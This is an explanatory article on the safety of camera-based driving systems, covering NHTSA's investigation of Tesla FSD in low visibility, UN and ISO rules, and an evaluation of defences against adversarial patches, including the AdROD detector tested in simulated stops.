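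Handing control to the driver makes most sense when the driver can see better than the car. A driver can still see clearly through the windscreen when there is mud on a side camera, but in dense fog sees little more than the camera does. The driver also has to be paying attention, which the car can't always detect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the cabin camera doesn't monitor drivers whose sunglasses hide their eyes. Drivers tend to put on sunglasses when the sun is low, which is also when glare is worst for the forward cameras. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), monitoring will be available more often for drivers wearing hats and sunglasses, but will be less strict in the faster driving profiles.

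A car with no driver, or one whose driver doesn't respond, has to bring itself to a safe stop. On a quiet street, it can pull over within seconds. In the middle lane of a motorway, stopping at once may be more dangerous than continuing slowly to the hard shoulder, which requires some working sensors. The monitor therefore has to report the problem while the sensors still work well enough for the car to stop safely.

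### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers too late when visibility is poor. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision, and it relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver.

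On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD after four reported crashes. It wanted to know whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed. In one of the four crashes, in November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported that crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day.

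NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified by then.

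The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. The agency is concerned about both the original and the updated software, but it has not concluded that either is defective. The numbers don't give a crash rate. The vehicles have FSD available, but their owners may seldom use it, and NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Crash reports also omit drives in which the warning came in time.

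On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking for the data that would fill these gaps. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, and its main examples are glare, fog and airborne dust. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights may deal with them. For each condition, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, to alert the driver and to disengage. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during each second of delay.

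NHTSA also asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many correct and false detections its degradation monitors produced. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in a 2024 update, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they had to intervene.

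Tesla was due to answer NHTSA's information requests by 12 August 2026. The agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In mid-October, the case was still an engineering analysis, and Digital Trends listed no recall arising from it. Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD in November and claimed "more natural speed handling" in bad weather. Better speed handling is useful in rain, but NHTSA is investigating whether the car detects when its view is degraded.

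### Binding rules and voluntary standards

NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall, but only once cars are on the road. European countries and Japan, among others, approve each vehicle type before sale under regulations drawn up at the United Nations. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied in the European Union to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor for attacks after sale. The regulation leaves the choice of technique largely to the manufacturer, so it doesn't require a patch detector, for example.

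The regulation also may not cover every attack on perception. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Replacing images on the camera cable is clearly such a threat, but a manufacturer could argue that putting a sticker on a stop sign is not, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics.

UN Regulation 157 covers poor visibility more directly, but it applies only to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver takes over on request. The system must detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its sensors' range, for instance by slowing down or handing over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before starting a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping in its lane. At 100 km/h, it travels 278 metres in that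 time. FSD (Supervised) doesn't fall under this regulation, because its driver is supposed to supervise at all times.

The ISO documents are voluntary, but a carmaker may use them to show an approval authority that it has done its work properly, and may write them into contracts with suppliers. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, sets out how to analyse threats and rate their risk, and Kühr and colleagues used it to rate camera attacks. The standard sets no minimum score against any attack.

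ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works as designed can still miss a lorry against a low sun. Engineers applying the standard identify the conditions that trigger such hazards (such as fog, glare or a dirty lens), test the system under them and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not clearly cover a sticker placed on a stop sign to fool the classifier. A careful manufacturer would analyse that case under both ISO 21448 and a cybersecurity standard.

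ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, extends this kind of safety work to AI in vehicles, including how training data is chosen and how a system is monitored after release. Engineers applying it to a soiling network would ask whether the training images contain the kinds of dirt the car will meet, and whether similar images have leaked into the test set.

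On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, whether or not a driver has to be ready to take over. According to Digital Trends, the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, sets requirements for hazard response and driver interaction, and calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations. In Europe, the Dutch regulator gave FSD (Supervised) provisional approval in April 2026, and a vote on EU-wide approval could come as early as December.

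## Do these defences make a moving vehicle safer?

Most experiments on input-side defences measure performance on single frames, by counting the images in which a detector finds a sign or an attack succeeds. A defence can improve that score without changing where the car stops, and can even make the driving worse.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the car begins to stop once the detector has found the stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, including two in a row. A detector that finds the sign in five of ten frames scores 50% regardless of which five they are. The car stops if the five frames are consecutive, but drives past the sign if they are every other frame, because no two are in a row.

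An average over frames also ignores distance. Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and moved a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an ordinary detector until the camera was 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop if it reacts within a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it should already be braking before the patch starts to work.

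As the car approaches, the object fills more of the picture, which can help either the attacker or the defender. The patch failed at long range because the camera couldn't capture its pattern well enough. Lasers and other strong lights tend to be less effective at close range, where an object has more visible detail to disrupt.

An error changes the car's path only if it reaches the planner. The *SoK* by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, which covers 121 papers, graphs how each attack's errors cause one another and under what conditions. A patch that hides a parked car affects the planner only if the camera outweighs the other sensors, the misses last until the tracker drops the parked car, and the parked car is close and in the way. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames may still disturb tracking. Misleading the prediction of another vehicle's path takes a more persistent error, although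 a tracker that has locked on to a wrong position can itself make the error persist.

The graphs are expert judgements and give no probabilities. Fifteen outside researchers reviewed examples and largely agreed with them.

Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in this analysis had been tested with sensor fusion. An attack that erases a car from the LiDAR data may achieve nothing if the camera still shows the car. Zhang and colleagues did not do the same count for defences, but defences are usually tested against attacks from the same literature. If a paper reports cutting an attack's success rate from 70% to 20%, that reduction can overstate or understate the gain in safety. Some of the repaired frames may never have mattered, because another sensor or the tracker would have made up for them. The remaining successful attacks may also all fall in the second before the car has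 to brake.

Complete driving software also differs from the short chains of networks that researchers often test. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths an object's past path before predicting its future path, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack relies on a wrong prediction for a parked car, so it would probably fail against Apollo.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports simulations in which errors of more than 10 metres in the estimated distance to the car ahead led to sudden acceleration and a collision. That figure is a rough benchmark for the filter tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues. Under the strongest attack, when the car ahead was within 20 metres, the average error was still far above 10 metres after median blurring. Beyond 20 metres, the average error was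 below 10 metres even without a filter. The filter may therefore have removed several metres of error without preventing a crash, although errors vary between frames and an error below 10 metres isn't necessarily safe.

Tolerance of a few bad frames isn't universal either. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two driving models that turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, with no separate tracker in between. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, and scored each drive as

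driving score = share of route completed × penalty factor,

where each collision or traffic violation lowers the penalty factor. A model called Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. With one camera frame in 11 blurred, or about two a second, it scored 36. A defence that repaired ten frames out of 11 might therefore not be enough for such a model.

These scores can also hide more dangerous driving. The other model, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With one frame in 11 blurred, it scored 70 because it finished the route but ran a red light. The tests covered a single route of 1,130 metres, and some attacks raised Interfuser's score to 100, so small differences mean little.

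### What delays and false alarms cost

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 0.6 metres while a 20-millisecond filter runs, before the detector can start. It travels 30 to 60 metres during diffusion cleaning, which takes one to two seconds per image. Braking from that speed at 5 metres per second squared takes 90 metres, so the filter's delay hardly matters, but diffusion cleaning lengthens the stop by a third to two-thirds.

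A slow defence can also make one sensor's data lag behind another's. Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded street scene, and a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A purifier that delayed the camera images by a second could cause a similar mismatch without any attacker. The car could delay the LiDAR data to match, but then both inputs would be a second old.

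A defence that changes an object's label from frame to frame can also make the tracker lose the object's history. In another recorded scene, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for the supposed motorcycle, and for a while it had too little history to predict where the vehicle would go. An unstable purifier could cause the same error by accident.

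At 30 frames a second, a detector checks 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 108 false alarms an hour. A small test with no false alarms doesn't rule out such a rate. Sahu and colleagues' detector raised none on 1,780 clean samples, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.17%, or about 180 false alarms an hour.

The obvious remedy is to react only to several alarms in a row. If false alarms struck frames independently, three in a row would occur with a probability of 0.001³ per frame, or about once in 9,300 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, and whatever triggered a false alarm, such as low sun on a wet road, is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. Let N be the number of frames an hour, a the false-alarm rate, and ρ the probability that a false alarm repeats in the next frame. The number of times an hour that a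 run of false alarms reaches k frames is then

N·a·(1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1).

With ρ = 0.9, the 108 alarms form about 11 separate runs, and nearly 9 of those last at least three frames. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore removes only about a fifth of the interruptions. To reduce interruptions to one an hour, the car would have to wait for 24 alarms in a row. That takes 0.8 seconds, in which the car travels 24 metres at motorway speed.

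Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response to real attacks. A check that recognises each attacked frame with a probability of one half, independently of the others, takes 14 frames on average to produce them. An attacker whose pattern works only intermittently could lengthen the delay.

### AdROD: a detector that keeps changing

AdROD (2026), by Wu and colleagues, is one of the few camera defences with tests ranging from single frames to a simulated stop. It changes the detector's internal settings as well as the image, so it is not purely an input-side defence, and a carmaker needs access to the network to use it.

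The idea is to deprive the attacker of a fixed target. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces settings for another network, turns random numbers into a small change to the car's original detector. For a layer with settings Θ, the new settings are

Θ′ = Θ + B·A,

where B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. A layer with 256 × 256 settings has 65,536 of them, but with tables four numbers wide, B and A together contain only 2,048. This saving makes it practical to generate new detectors for every frame.

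The same random numbers also determine how AdROD scrambles the image. It rearranges the pixels within each 4-by-4 block, using a different order for red, green and blue. Each generated detector is trained only on unattacked images, scrambled in that detector's own way. The success rate of one attack on stop signs was 61.3% with random settings alone, 49.8% with scrambling alone and 19.5% with both. Scrambling the image for an ordinary detector without retraining it made the attack succeed more often and reduced mAP on clean images from 56.2 to 13.2.

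The continuous version, AdROD-I, runs ten generated detectors on each frame. It keeps the confident detections, plus a few uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most, because accepting every detection would recover hidden signs but add many false objects. A patch rarely suppresses all ten detectors equally, so disagreement suggests a hidden object, whereas the detectors tend to respond similarly to ordinary false detections. AdROD-I then merges the detections it kept with those of the original detector.

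Wu and colleagues compared it with JPEG compression, adversarial training and several defences that remove or mask patches. They computed the patches against the undefended detector and added them to the images digitally. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over four attacks on stop signs and two on each of the other objects.

| Defence | Stop signs | People | Traffic lights | Cars | mAP, clean images |
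|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 64% | 59% | 89% | 56.2 |
| JPEG compression | 65% | 62% | 59% | 89% | 53.7 |
| Gradient smoothing | 52% | 43% | 26% | 66% | 47.2 |
| SAC | 66% | 38% | 9% | 59% | 55.8 |
| Jedi | 65% | 46% | 40% | 88% | not measured |
| ObjectSeeker | 57% | 43% | 40% | 89% | 55.7 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 16% | 66% | 36% | 56% | 53.9 |
| AdROD-I | 19% | 13% | 15% | 27% | 54.1 |

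AdROD-I remained effective on all four objects but lowered mAP on clean images by about 2 points. SAC did better on traffic lights, and adversarial training did better on the stop signs used in its training, but each did poorly on another object.

For the adaptive attacks, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole system except the random numbers it will draw on the road. This attacker samples some detectors from the hypernetwork and looks for a patch that hides a stop sign from all of them and from the original detector. The highest success rate was 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary attack. The attack was weaker when the attacker also tried to make the detectors agree with each other so that AdROD-I would not notice the hidden sign.

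Patches computed on ten sampled detectors succeeded less often against AdROD-I than patches computed on two, with success dropping from about 25% to between 15 and 18%. They were also much weaker against the undefended detector. The larger sample should have produced better patches, because it is closer to what the car will run. Wu and colleagues conclude that hiding a sign from many different detectors at once is hard. But the search may have got stuck, in which case a better search could still find a stronger patch.

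### The on-demand mode

Running ten detectors is slow. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded processor, the undefended detector handled 66.9 frames a second and AdROD-I handled 5.4. At 5.4 frames a second, a car moving at 40 km/h would travel about 2 metres between results.

AdROD-II, the on-demand version, normally runs only the original detector and a simple tracker, which adds about 3% to the running time. When a car drives away or passes out of view, its bounding box usually shrinks before it disappears. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly, the tracker estimates its position for the next three frames. If the detector still hasn't found the object by then, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until one finds it.

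While active, this mode averages 13.9 frames a second, or 72 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues compare that with a typical deadline of 100 milliseconds, but their timing figures imply that a frame needing all ten detectors takes nearly 200 milliseconds.

The three-frame wait is a compromise between stopping attacks and starting the extra detectors unnecessarily. In the outdoor test with the printed patch, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames when AdROD-II reacted after one frame, 5.8% after three and 7.9% after five. But reacting after one frame started the extra detectors at almost every momentary miss, including harmless ones.

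In the outdoor test on a private road, AdROD-I allowed the attack to succeed in only 2.5% of frames. AdROD-I and AdROD-II both did worse on footage that a third party recorded from a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. Without a defence, two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames. AdROD-I reduced these rates to 31% and 22%, and AdROD-II reduced both to 34%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 frames each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the defence left far more attacked frames unrepaired than on the private road.

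### Simulated stops at a sign

Wu and colleagues then drove a simulated car towards a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with the detector controlling the brakes. Without an attack, the car always stopped before the line. Under attack, the undefended car did rapidly worse as its speed increased. With either version of AdROD, the car made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still made every stop with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II, because the car passed the sign before the tracker had seen enough of it.

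Up to 35 km/h, AdROD-II stopped the car with slightly more room before the line than AdROD-I did, because it tracked the sign steadily once triggered. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I left more room, because AdROD-II's three-frame wait used up more of the braking distance.

These runs assumed that the detector produces 20 results a second, which AdROD-I can't do on the Jetson. In a further test, the detector ran as slowly as five times a second while the controls still updated 20 times a second. AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h, whereas AdROD-II missed more stops at 5 to 10 results a second. AdROD-I's low frame rate therefore did less harm than its speed figures suggest, at least for a stationary sign at city speeds, but a pedestrian stepping into the road would leave less time to react.

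### What a sound test would include

A convincing test must state its threat model, include an attacker who knows the defence, check ordinary driving, and measure timing on hardware that fits in a vehicle. It must also use closed-loop driving, in which the car's reactions affect what its sensors record next. AdROD meets each of these requirements at least partly.

| Requirement | What Wu and colleagues tested | What remains open |
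|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Visible patterns that hide, mislabel or displace a real object | Signs and objects that don't exist |
| Informed attacker | Two adaptive attacks on AdROD-I, using digital patches | Attacks on AdROD-II's trigger, and adaptive patches in the driving tests |
| Clean-road performance | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, and simulated stops without an attack | False activations and needless braking per hour |
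| Timing on vehicle hardware | Frame rates on an embedded processor | The slowest frames, and competition from the car's other software |
| Closed-loop driving | Simulated stops at up to 40 km/h | Other sensors, maps, higher speeds and rival defences |

An attacker could also exploit a gap that Wu and colleagues acknowledge in AdROD-II. The tracker triggers the extra detectors when it loses a sign it has been following, so it never triggers them if a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view. Wu and colleagues suggest running the extra detectors at regular intervals as a fallback.

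The comparison matters as much as the simulator. The researcher should drive the same route under all four combinations of attack or no attack and defence or no defence. The attacked drive without the defence shows whether the attack endangers the car. In one case described in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a patch misled a driving agent's network into choosing a left turn, but the agent's GPS-based rules blocked it. Without an undefended drive for comparison, a defence would have been credited with preventing a turn that the rules would have blocked anyway. The unattacked drives show how much the defence worsens normal driving. *Dirty Road Can Attack* tests filters on lane centring and measures both how often the attack succeeded and how often the car still drove properly without an attack.

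Few other input-side defences have been tested in closed-loop driving. *Off the Rails* came closer by evaluating three filters on the planned path rather than the detector's output. With any of the filters in place, the attack still made one of its planners produce off-road paths in over 39% of cases and wrong-way driving in over 22%.

Sahu and colleagues ran their attacks in a closed loop but tested their detector only on recorded frames. It labelled all 4,450 samples correctly, including attacked ones, but it had been trained on the same three types of attack, and the attacker didn't know about the detector. The study leaves the car's response to an alarm, such as parking safely, to future work, so the result doesn't show how many of the simulated crashes the detector would have prevented.

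*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests a defence in a closed loop, for the related problem of vehicles that share their sensor data. In its simulation, one vehicle misreported its position by up to half a metre, which made another brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads. A checking method called PoseGuard detected the manipulation in all 22 attacked runs. With so few runs, the true miss rate could be as high as about 13%, and detecting a false position does not by itself prevent the braking.

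For LiDAR, the jamming simulation by Sato and colleagues is the clearest closed-loop comparison of two sensor designs. Pulse fingerprints prevented every collision in the simulation, but the attacker had not adapted to them, and the team's later, stronger jamming worked despite them.
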